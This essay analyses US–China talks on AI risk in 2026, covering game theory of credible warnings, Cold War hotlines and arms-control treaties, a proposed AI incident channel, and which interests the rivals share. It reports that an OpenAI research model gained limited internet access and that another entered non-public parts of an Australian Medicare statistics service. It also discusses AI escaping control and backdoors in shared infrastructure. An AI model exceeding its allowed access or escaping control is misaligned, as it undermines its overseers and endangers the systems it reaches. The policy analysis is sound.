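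The presidents' statements on AI and weapons are claims of restraint. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons counts as a win by the standards of US–China arms control because the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. The Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. If so, the statement was probably true but changed neither side's conduct. Neither government has explained how the wider understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)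 noted.

Talks can at least make states' claims about human control of AI more exact. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai for the United States and China to define "meaningful human control". Jiang wants to prevent them from using identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Either state could still lie, but a definition would make a false claim easier to recognise.

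A warning of danger can also fail the test if the speaker would gain from the listener's caution. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent's claim that Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and lack guardrails. American companies that compete with these free models would benefit if Beijing restricted them. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold it back. An evaluation cited in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* is better evidence of the danger than Bessent's word, and Chinese engineers can repeat it. It found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

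In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much exaggeration talk can survive. Suppose the danger from a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the speaker wants them to exceed it by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the precautions taken and those it wants. The speaker can then use N different grades of warning and be believed only if

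2N(N − 1)b < 1

If b is 0.1, the speaker can credibly say only "low" or "high". If b is 1/4 or more, the speaker's statements carry no information. A scale with five grades would need b below 1/40. 玉渊谭天's list for the November talks includes a common scale for AI risks, which would settle what the grades mean. But if each government wants the other to be rather more careful than the danger warrants, neither can rely on the other's reports unless the scale is coarse or someone can check the reports.

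The message that matters most in a crisis, "that was an accident", also fails as cheap talk, because an attacker would send it too. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent, a program that acts by itself, inside a power company's network. They think an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would plead accident in either case, its plea leaves the odds unchanged. But Washington could also send instructions for shutting the agent out. Suppose it would do so 80 per cent of the time after an accident, but only 10 per cent of the time during an attack. If the instructions arrive and work, the probability of an accident becomes

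(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Help like this is more convincing than words alone, because a state carrying out a real attack would ruin it by helping. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is persuasive for the same reason.

### Hotlines, naval rules and lists of nuclear sites

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in full. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The link carried typed text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

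Washington and Moscow first used their direct link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast. President Lyndon Johnson told Premier Alexei Kosygin over the link that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, which prevented a possible misreading of the flights. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see what it did, so Moscow did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast in response.

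The two navies had more frequent trouble. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft harassed and sometimes struck each other. On 25 May 1972 the governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and not aim weapons in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had ended many other contacts. The usual estimates are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. These counts are rough, and relations had improved for other reasons by 1972, so the agreement cannot be credited with the whole decline. It also had two advantages over a promise about AI. Neither navy wanted a collision, and a captain could see whether the ship opposite was following the rules.

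In a narrower arrangement, India and Pakistan agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of their sites with coordinates. The 35th consecutive exchange took place on 1 January 2026, even though the two countries had fought for four days the previous May. Neither inspects the other's sites, and each reportedly suspected the other of leaving an enrichment plant off an early list. Still, each side has a reason to tell the truth about most sites, because a country that hides a plant gives up the agreement's protection for it.

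The American experience with China has been worse. *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a Dominican Republic Post reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, lists a secure telephone link that Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on in 1997 and a military hotline that has existed since 2008. The military line allows each side 48 hours to respond, and American officials complain that sometimes nobody picks up. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

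Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the chain of command. In a passage quoted by AsiaOne, she wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The defence ministry's remark suggests another reason, that Beijing regards answering as a favour it can withhold. Either problem would be a serious weakness in a crisis over AI. Jiang warns that one country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might retaliate before it understood what had happened. Reuters writes in the same AsiaOne report that a government would have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

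### The AI incident channel

Researchers had proposed a line for AI emergencies well before the governments took up the idea, for example in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, June 2024). Most of the explanation of what the AI incident channel is for has come from American officials. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) says the original proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. In October Bessent spoke more loosely of a notice if something goes wrong with AI, and he told Brown that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

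*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left out chip export controls. Beijing was slow to commit publicly. On 24 September a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency line, and the spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) ("Have China and the US Agreed to Set Up an Emergency Hotline on AI Safety?"). The State Council confirmed the channel two days later. China's account of the summit adds only the general aim that the two countries should "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

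The two governments have left the threshold for an alert open, and neither has said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Each gap makes the others worse. An officer who does not know what counts as an incident will ask a superior, and the superior will hesitate if an alert might be taken as an admission of guilt. Silence would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had the authority to report an incident.

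The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 are a model for the staffing. They still exchange notices about arms agreements day and night in a fixed format. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks a similar format would force the US and Chinese governments to work out the technical and organisational details. It would also suit the Chinese system that Freeman describes, because leaders could decide in advance what a routine notice contains and who may send it.

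But while a government knows when it launches a missile, it may not know what a private laboratory's model has done. Al-Sayed notes that American companies submit their models for government review only voluntarily, and that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. She concludes that a channel of this kind is pointless unless the state also regulates AI companies. That goes slightly too far, since a government that learns of an accident late can still deny having ordered it. But the earliest and most believable warnings would have to start inside a company.

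### Would OpenAI's pause have called for a warning?

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent put the American proposal to Chinese officials in New York, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause lasted until 1 October, so it covered all of Xi's visit to Washington.

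Whether Washington should have warned Beijing, had the channel existed, depends on the threshold. Bessent's loose October wording would have required a notice, because something had gone wrong with AI. The original proposal was limited to threats to national security, so it would probably not have required one for limited access alone. Senator Maria Cantwell's hotline proposal, reported in Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), falls between these. It names loss of control over an autonomous system, but the test is whether the incident threatens either country's security.

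A more useful threshold would be whether China might notice the model's activity and mistake it for an American operation. If the model had probed a Chinese network, or if OpenAI could not quickly rule this out, a warning would have been worth sending at once. Jiang's proposal allows for such uncertainty by letting a government say that an unusual AI operation is still under investigation. If the model had stayed on harmless American websites, Beijing could have done little with a warning. It would mainly have learned that an American laboratory's containment had failed and that some of the laboratory's best models were idle.

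According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese defenders would have found an American system inside a state network, which would call for a warning even if nothing was stolen.

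The theory of cheap talk explains when to believe a rival's warning, but a rival that knows about an incident sometimes has a reason to keep quiet. Bessent told Brown that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Beijing would want to hear about such a leak immediately, but an intelligence agency receiving the data might prefer that the leak continue.

### Why Geneva achieved little

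The United States and China sent different kinds of officials to their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation was mainly technical, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the meeting's drift into politics and trade. According to Singer's (2026) Carnegie Endowment article, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks and the Chinese wanted Washington to lift export controls.

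Both governments could have foreseen this. A few weeks earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) had predicted that China would complain about export controls and the United States about the use of AI in human rights abuses. It advised them to move quickly to subjects on which their interests aligned. Each side probably chose its delegates according to what it wanted from the meeting. China wanted chips and the United States refused to trade them for safety commitments, so sending more Chinese engineers would not by itself have saved the meeting.

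The first session of the 2026 talks removed part of the mismatch, because economic officials led both teams and the American proposal left out chips. Singer also sees a deeper change. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the results resembled his company's. If Chinese specialists now find the same dangers in their own work, the United States no longer has to persuade them that those dangers are real.

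### Three proposals for the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest technical exchange, not a negotiation. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Export controls, open-source policy and China's access to American models would stay off the agenda. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's. They call this "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher.

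MacCarthy and Schonander argue against two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biology and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the exchange has restored "a minimum level of trust". So they think talks can begin, but not go very far, without trust.

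Singer's advice is similar. He would start with how to test models for extreme risks, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He rejects any "chips for safety" deal and any grand bargain to end the competition. But he aims somewhat higher, because he wants both governments to agree that the extreme risks are real and that they share an interest in managing them.

Technical exchanges like these suit rivals because each side can check much of what the other tells it. Chinese engineers who learn a testing method can try it on their own models and see whether it finds faults. They cannot tell whether the Americans kept a better method to themselves, but the one they received still works. Parallel measures also suit rivals, because neither country loses if the other fails to follow. But they are hardly cooperation, since neither side acts in return for what the other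 does. When a government would hold back only if its rival did too, sharing testing methods will not be enough.

Lonergan starts from the danger of war. She treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In her view, they are not arms control because they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and no one enforces or verifies them. By her standard, the dialogue can succeed even if both countries keep building stronger models, but it fails if they remain as likely as before to mistake an accident for an attack.

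The Brookings plan's initial list also omits military command, which leaves out her concern about nuclear-armed militaries that use AI in their decisions. Specialists could hold productive meetings on model testing while neither military had anyone who would answer the other's calls. The two plans are compatible but need different participants, and a single forum under economic officials may serve neither well.

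### What talks may cost

The premise is easy to accept for the incident channel, which needs some staff on call and agreed wording. Preventing a single retaliation would be worth far more than that effort. The premise is more contestable for the dialogue, which brings knowledgeable people together for longer and with a less definite purpose.

One objection is that talks give a rival time to catch up while the other side hesitates. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires anyone to pause, and Washington tightened its chip controls in November despite the prospect of talks. McGuire, who wants even tougher controls, agrees that escalating them would not rule out cooperation on safety, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The objection does apply if a government delays measures to avoid upsetting the talks. Such delays are hard for outsiders to detect because they leave little evidence.

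Talks may also leak know-how. Singer would bar each side from explaining how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risks. He wants American officials to prepare with AI companies, which know best what a conversation might reveal, but to remember that the companies have their own interests. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. These rules reduce the risk but depend on knowing in advance which safety methods would also help a rival's weapons or products.

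The complaint that talks lend a rival standing is harder to answer. Bessent himself described the parties as "the number one and the number two AI powers in the world", according to Dominican Republic Post, which is recognition a Chinese official would welcome. But China already held that rank because of its models before the talks began, and regular meetings of specialists would confer less prestige than a state visit.

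Former American officials also argue that Washington learns from the contact. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Without them, she asked, how could it understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*)? Her remarks are a good answer to Americans who think that only China gains from talks. But they also give Beijing a reason to send officials who know little and will reveal little, and it would have most reason to keep home the specialists whom all three proposals need.

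## Which interests rival states share

Even talks that require little of either government are pointless if the two have no interests in common. The second premise is that some of their interests overlap. For example, neither Washington nor Beijing wants an accidental nuclear war. But a state may share an interest with its rival and still refuse to act on it, for instance because the rival would gain more. Listing the things that both sides dislike is therefore not enough to show that they would cooperate.

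### Possible enemies with a common interest

In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based arms control on the shared interests of potential enemies. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted some bargaining with the Soviet Union. Schelling and Halperin's claim was bold because they located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

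Their main worry was a war that neither side wanted. Suppose both superpowers prefer peace, but whichever strikes first can destroy most of the other's missiles. In a crisis, each has a reason to attack because it thinks the other may be about to. "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Gavin (2026) in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. By this logic, the United States could be safer if Soviet missiles were harder to destroy, although Jervis notes that the early writers rarely said so outright. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year as the quoted passage, Schelling named three things that potential enemies could gain by working together: a lower chance of war, a more limited war if one came, and cheaper preparations for it.

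Gavin points out that Schelling also wanted to exploit the danger he hoped to reduce. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he advised President Kennedy that any American nuclear strike should aim to frighten Moscow with the risk of general war, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Two states that both dread a disaster can still threaten each other with it. The same could happen with AI if one government took risks in the hope that the other would back down first.

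### Cooperation is not harmony

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, what each state does for its own reasons already suits the others, so they need no agreement. China and the United States would be in harmony if both protected their power grids against rogue AI agents. Cooperation requires each state to change its conduct for the other. The two countries would be cooperating if each agreed to keep its military agents out of the other's grid on condition that the other did the same.

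An agreement can make no difference because rival states have too little in common, or because they have so much in common that both would behave the same way without it.

### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself. A state that expects to fight its rival one day has reason to care about them. Suppose a deal is worth *a* to state A and *b* to state B, and A subtracts some fraction *r* of B's gain from its own. A then values the deal at

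a − r × b

Suppose state A values a deal at its own gain minus r times B's gain, where r ranges from 0, if A doesn't care what B gets, to 1, if A counts every gain for B as an equal loss for itself. A deal worth 4 to A and 6 to B then has a value to A of 4 − 6r. If r is above 2/3, that value is negative, and A turns down a deal that would have made it better off. B would still want the deal because it gets the larger share.

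A deal that spares each side a loss of 100 is worth 100 − 100r to each. This is positive at any r below 1, so even very suspicious rivals should want the deal.

The deal survives because the two losses are equal. A trade deal worth exactly 100 to each side would pass the same test, but the benefits of trade or technology rarely divide evenly, whereas a nuclear war or a runaway epidemic would ruin both countries. The size of the loss also helps, because avoiding a large loss can outweigh a side benefit to the rival. If the deal that spares each side a loss of 100 also gives B an extra 10, A values it at 100 − 110r and accepts it up to an r of about 0.91. For these two reasons, rivals agree more easily on shared dangers than on sharing benefits. But a shared danger may not be enough when the losses are unequal. If A would lose 100 in a disaster and B only 40, B values preventing it at 40 −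 100r and loses interest once r passes 0.4.

The value of r depends on the subject as well as on the rival. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains when a rival could turn its gain into force against them. Negotiators have bargained openly over relative gains. In the naval talks between the world wars, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan's fleet.

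### The test ban of 1963

By the late 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere were spreading fallout around the world, and researchers were finding radioactive strontium-90 in milk. Both governments stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. Neither was willing to stop for good while the other continued. Ending the tests therefore required cooperation in Keohane's sense.

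The Americans and Soviets could not agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would spy, offered two or three. The dispute fit the usual pattern described in *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry, in which the Americans asked for inspection first and disarmament later, and the Soviets asked for the reverse.

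The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, and the final talks took less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty served both the United States and the Soviet Union without requiring either to give up anything vital. It reduced their people's exposure to fallout but let them keep testing weapons underground, and each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Both also hoped that the ban would make it harder for other countries to build the bomb, but China and France refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Kennedy had told his negotiator, Averell Harriman,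 to find out whether Khrushchev would help to restrain the Chinese programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, although his relations with Beijing were terrible by then.

### Keeping the bomb from others

Five years later the superpowers agreed on a broader version of that aim in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised not to pass them on. American and Soviet diplomats worked out the main text together. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts in Geneva while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming it.

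The biggest obstacle had been West Germany. Washington had considered a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation, and Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. President Johnson let the plan lapse. This was a real concession, because the fleet was meant to reassure an ally that might otherwise have wanted its own bomb. Gavin notes that stability between the superpowers and the effort to stop the bomb from spreading can work against each other. An ally that sees its protector become vulnerable may conclude that it needs its own weapons.

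The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate postponed its vote but approved the treaty the following March. Kennedy had feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances and the expense of nuclear weapons also discouraged countries from building them.

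In both cases self-interest was enough to produce an agreement, and neither superpower had to think well of the other. But neither agreement restricted the core of their rivalry. The test ban let both sides continue the arms race with underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed its heaviest duties on third countries.

### Criminals and terrorists with powerful models

The closest AI equivalent to the 1968 treaty is the protocol Scott Bessent described in May 2026 to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would threaten both the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-border crime among the reasons rivals work together, and cites American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrencies.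 According to the Xinhua account that Xiong reproduced, Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against drugs and online fraud had brought results and could go further.

Precautions would burden the two sides unequally. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Suppose that a ban on releasing powerful open models would spare each country a loss of 10, but China would lose 7 in influence and business and the United States only 1. China's net gain is 3 and America's is 9, so China values the ban at 3 − 9r, where r is the weight it puts on America's gain, and rejects the ban once r exceeds 1/3. The 1968 treaty did not have this problem, because neither superpower made a practice of giving away nuclear weapons.

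Rval states' interests also conflict over protecting models from theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without revealing their own defences. Better security would hinder criminal gangs in both countries, but also each government's spies, who may want the other side's models. Rivals share a stronger interest in helping each other catch people who misuse AI than in deciding who may have it.

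### AI that escapes human control

If an AI system escaped its developers' control and began to act against people generally, its country of origin would gain nothing over its rival. Relative gains should therefore matter least here, and this is the best AI example of a shared loss. Bucknall and colleagues think that a state might even share a reliable way to stop AI from copying or improving itself without approval, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too, and the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

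But rivals will cooperate against a danger only if both believe in it. Suppose that a joint precaution costs each country 2 and would prevent a loss of 100. A government that puts the chance of that loss at 10 per cent expects a net benefit of 8. A government that puts it at 1 per cent expects to lose 1, and will refuse even if it doesn't care about relative gains. The similar test results from Shanghai AI Lab and Anthropic suggest that specialists in the two countries are beginning to see the same risks. It is less clear that their leaders do. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, while Donald Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

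A precaution may also burden one state more than the other. Sharing a safety technique requires little sacrifice, but slowing down would hurt the leading country more because it could lose its lead. Both governments can sincerely want to avoid losing control of AI and still disagree about who should give up more to prevent it.

### Human control of nuclear and other weapons

Breaking Defense (2025) ranks human control of nuclear weapons first among the common interests of the United States and China in military AI. According to the White House's summary of their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a prudent and responsible way, but that commitment is too vague to rule anything out.

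Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima statement as also promising to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. The published sentence is narrower and requires only that a person make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could still comply while using AI to interpret radar signals, rank targets and advise its president.

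China hesitated before Lima mainly because the United States had nothing to offer in return, rather than because China wanted machines to launch its missiles. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) explains that the United States had already required human involvement in nuclear decisions in its 2022 policy review, and had made the same pledge with Britain and France that year. Washington was therefore asking China to agree to something the United States was going to do anyway. This makes Lima closer to harmony than to cooperation. It is good evidence that the two countries' interests overlap on nuclear launch, but not that either would give something up for the other.

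The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen in November 2026 would go further, if China has accepted it. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it in one interview. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI means super intelligence). He then said it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third perhaps only the start of a campaign.

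China's own account does not confirm any of them, as Xi speaks in it only of keeping AI in general under human control. He had used much the same phrase at the White House two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so its reappearance in Shenzhen isn't evidence of a new agreement. China has not adopted the term "super intelligence" either. In September, its Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

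Much depends on what "major" means. CNAS (2022) noted that both countries' nuclear systems required a human decision but that defensive systems on ships did not. These systems have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and neither navy is likely to make them wait for an officer. Nobody has said whether "major" would cover a swarm of small drones, a cyberattack on a port or the jamming of a satellite. "Involved" is equally vague. It could describe an officer who studies one target for an hour, or one who approves a hundred targets in the same time because the computer recommended them. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that years of unofficial talks had not produced an agreed glossary, and that the Americans did not use the Chinese side's term "meaningful human control".

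Actions that few people would call major military operations can also have major consequences. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes that this convinced Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue. A rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the shootdown, because a person made the decision.

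*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons could attack command centres or nuclear forces very quickly. AI could help intelligence agencies find hidden missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Faster decisions could also leave leaders less time to correct a mistake. A rule about human control helps with rushed decisions and perhaps with autonomous attacks, but not with the search for submarines, where one side's success endangers the other. The two countries' interests therefore overlap most on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and much less on control of weapons that win battles through speed. Checking that the other side keeps a human in control is a separate difficulty.

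### Safety research that rivals could share

Working together on AI safety could make a rival stronger. Some safety methods also make models more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers was partly a safety technique, and it helped turn language models into successful products. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation in four areas of technical work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table gives an example of each area and the main risks they found.

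| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | Visitors learn how a data centre is protected; a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses the cluster or hides a backdoor in it |
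| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models |

They judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification usually confirms a claim about a system without making the system more capable. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes, to guard against planted flaws. They also recommend limiting in advance what a method can reveal. For example, the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory, allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

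Evaluations carry more risk because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also improves performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. This risk complicates proposals to begin the US–China AI dialogue with model testing. Scott Singer, a co-author of the paper, made one of those proposals, but his would ban explaining certain prompting methods, which avoids part of the risk. Testing for false or biased answers would also reveal much less than testing for cyberattacks.

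These ratings are the researchers' judgements about risk, and the researchers did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. A protocol may be safe to share because it contains so little that is new. Even so, the two governments could use the paper as a starting point. A common definition of an AI incident would help them settle the threshold for the AI incident channel, and neither side would have to hand over anything that improves a model.

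### Do rivals want the same things?

David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Americans deceive themselves about shared interests by assuming that their opponents want the same things. In his view, the United States is trying to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia are building up their forces to replace it. He argues that when Washington offers talks in the name of "stability", it is offering Beijing permanent second place. He thinks arms control with China is "destined to fail" because China will not limit the weapons it needs to rise. Hoping otherwise is dangerous, he adds, because it gives Americans an excuse to delay modernising their nuclear forces.

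He is writing about nuclear weapons, but his argument also applies to AI, which both governments regard as a source of national power. In the official accounts of the Beijing summit, "strategic stability" meant different things to each side, which supports his point about the word. Jervis also offers some support. Writing as the Cold War ended, Jervis thought that arms control had made its greatest progress because the Soviet Union itself had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev.

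But Trachtenberg's conclusion is much broader than his evidence. States with opposite aims can still want to avoid the same outcome, and that is enough for an agreement about it. Khrushchev told Western diplomats "We will bury you" in 1956, and seven years later he agreed to the test ban. Jervis points out that even in the Second World War, when each side was trying to destroy the other, both refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield. Every agreement with China would fail only if its leaders counted any American gain as an equal Chinese loss, even when the gain was avoiding a disaster that would destroy China too. A government that hopes to lead the world needs to avoid that disaster as much as its rival does.

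The parties to an agreement needn't have the same reasons for supporting it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences drew support from Americans who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over Moscow. Governments can differ in the same way as these domestic factions. China might accept a rule on nuclear launch to look responsible, and the United States might accept it to reduce the risk of accidents.

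Trachtenberg's objection is much stronger against limits on AI capability itself. If Beijing sees advanced AI as its route to first place, a cap on training would require it to give up what it is competing for. Neither the test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty required that of Moscow.

### If the winner takes all

Supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, often believe that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect examples of this view. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If this view is right, the loser has no chance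 to recover, and neither side can accept anything that speeds up its rival.

On this view, a country's reward is 4 if it races alone (T in the notation of the assurance game), 3 if both countries hold back (R), 2 if both race (P) and 0 if it holds back alone (S). These rewards create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may come soon, but change two of the numbers. They lower P from 2 to 1 because a race by both sides leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk of losing control, of misuse and of a preventive war. They lower T from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would take all. A country might need a large lead to dominate. Companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country about to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's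 data centres. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might be the first to lose control of it.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with its numbers a country never does worse by racing. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. By the threshold rule, it would have to be certain of the rival's restraint before holding back was as good as racing. The paper says its exact figures should not be relied on, and a small change to them would make its conclusion correct. A country that races alone also risks losing control of what it builds, but the matrix counts that risk only when both race. If that risk reduced T, the payoff for racing alone, to 2.5, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that the rival will do so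 is at least 2/3.

They also argue that a country's choice affects its rival's, since a government that sees its rival racing will conclude it must race too. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing modest government spending and the many advanced models that anyone could download. That is harder to maintain now that Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against Chinese models. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

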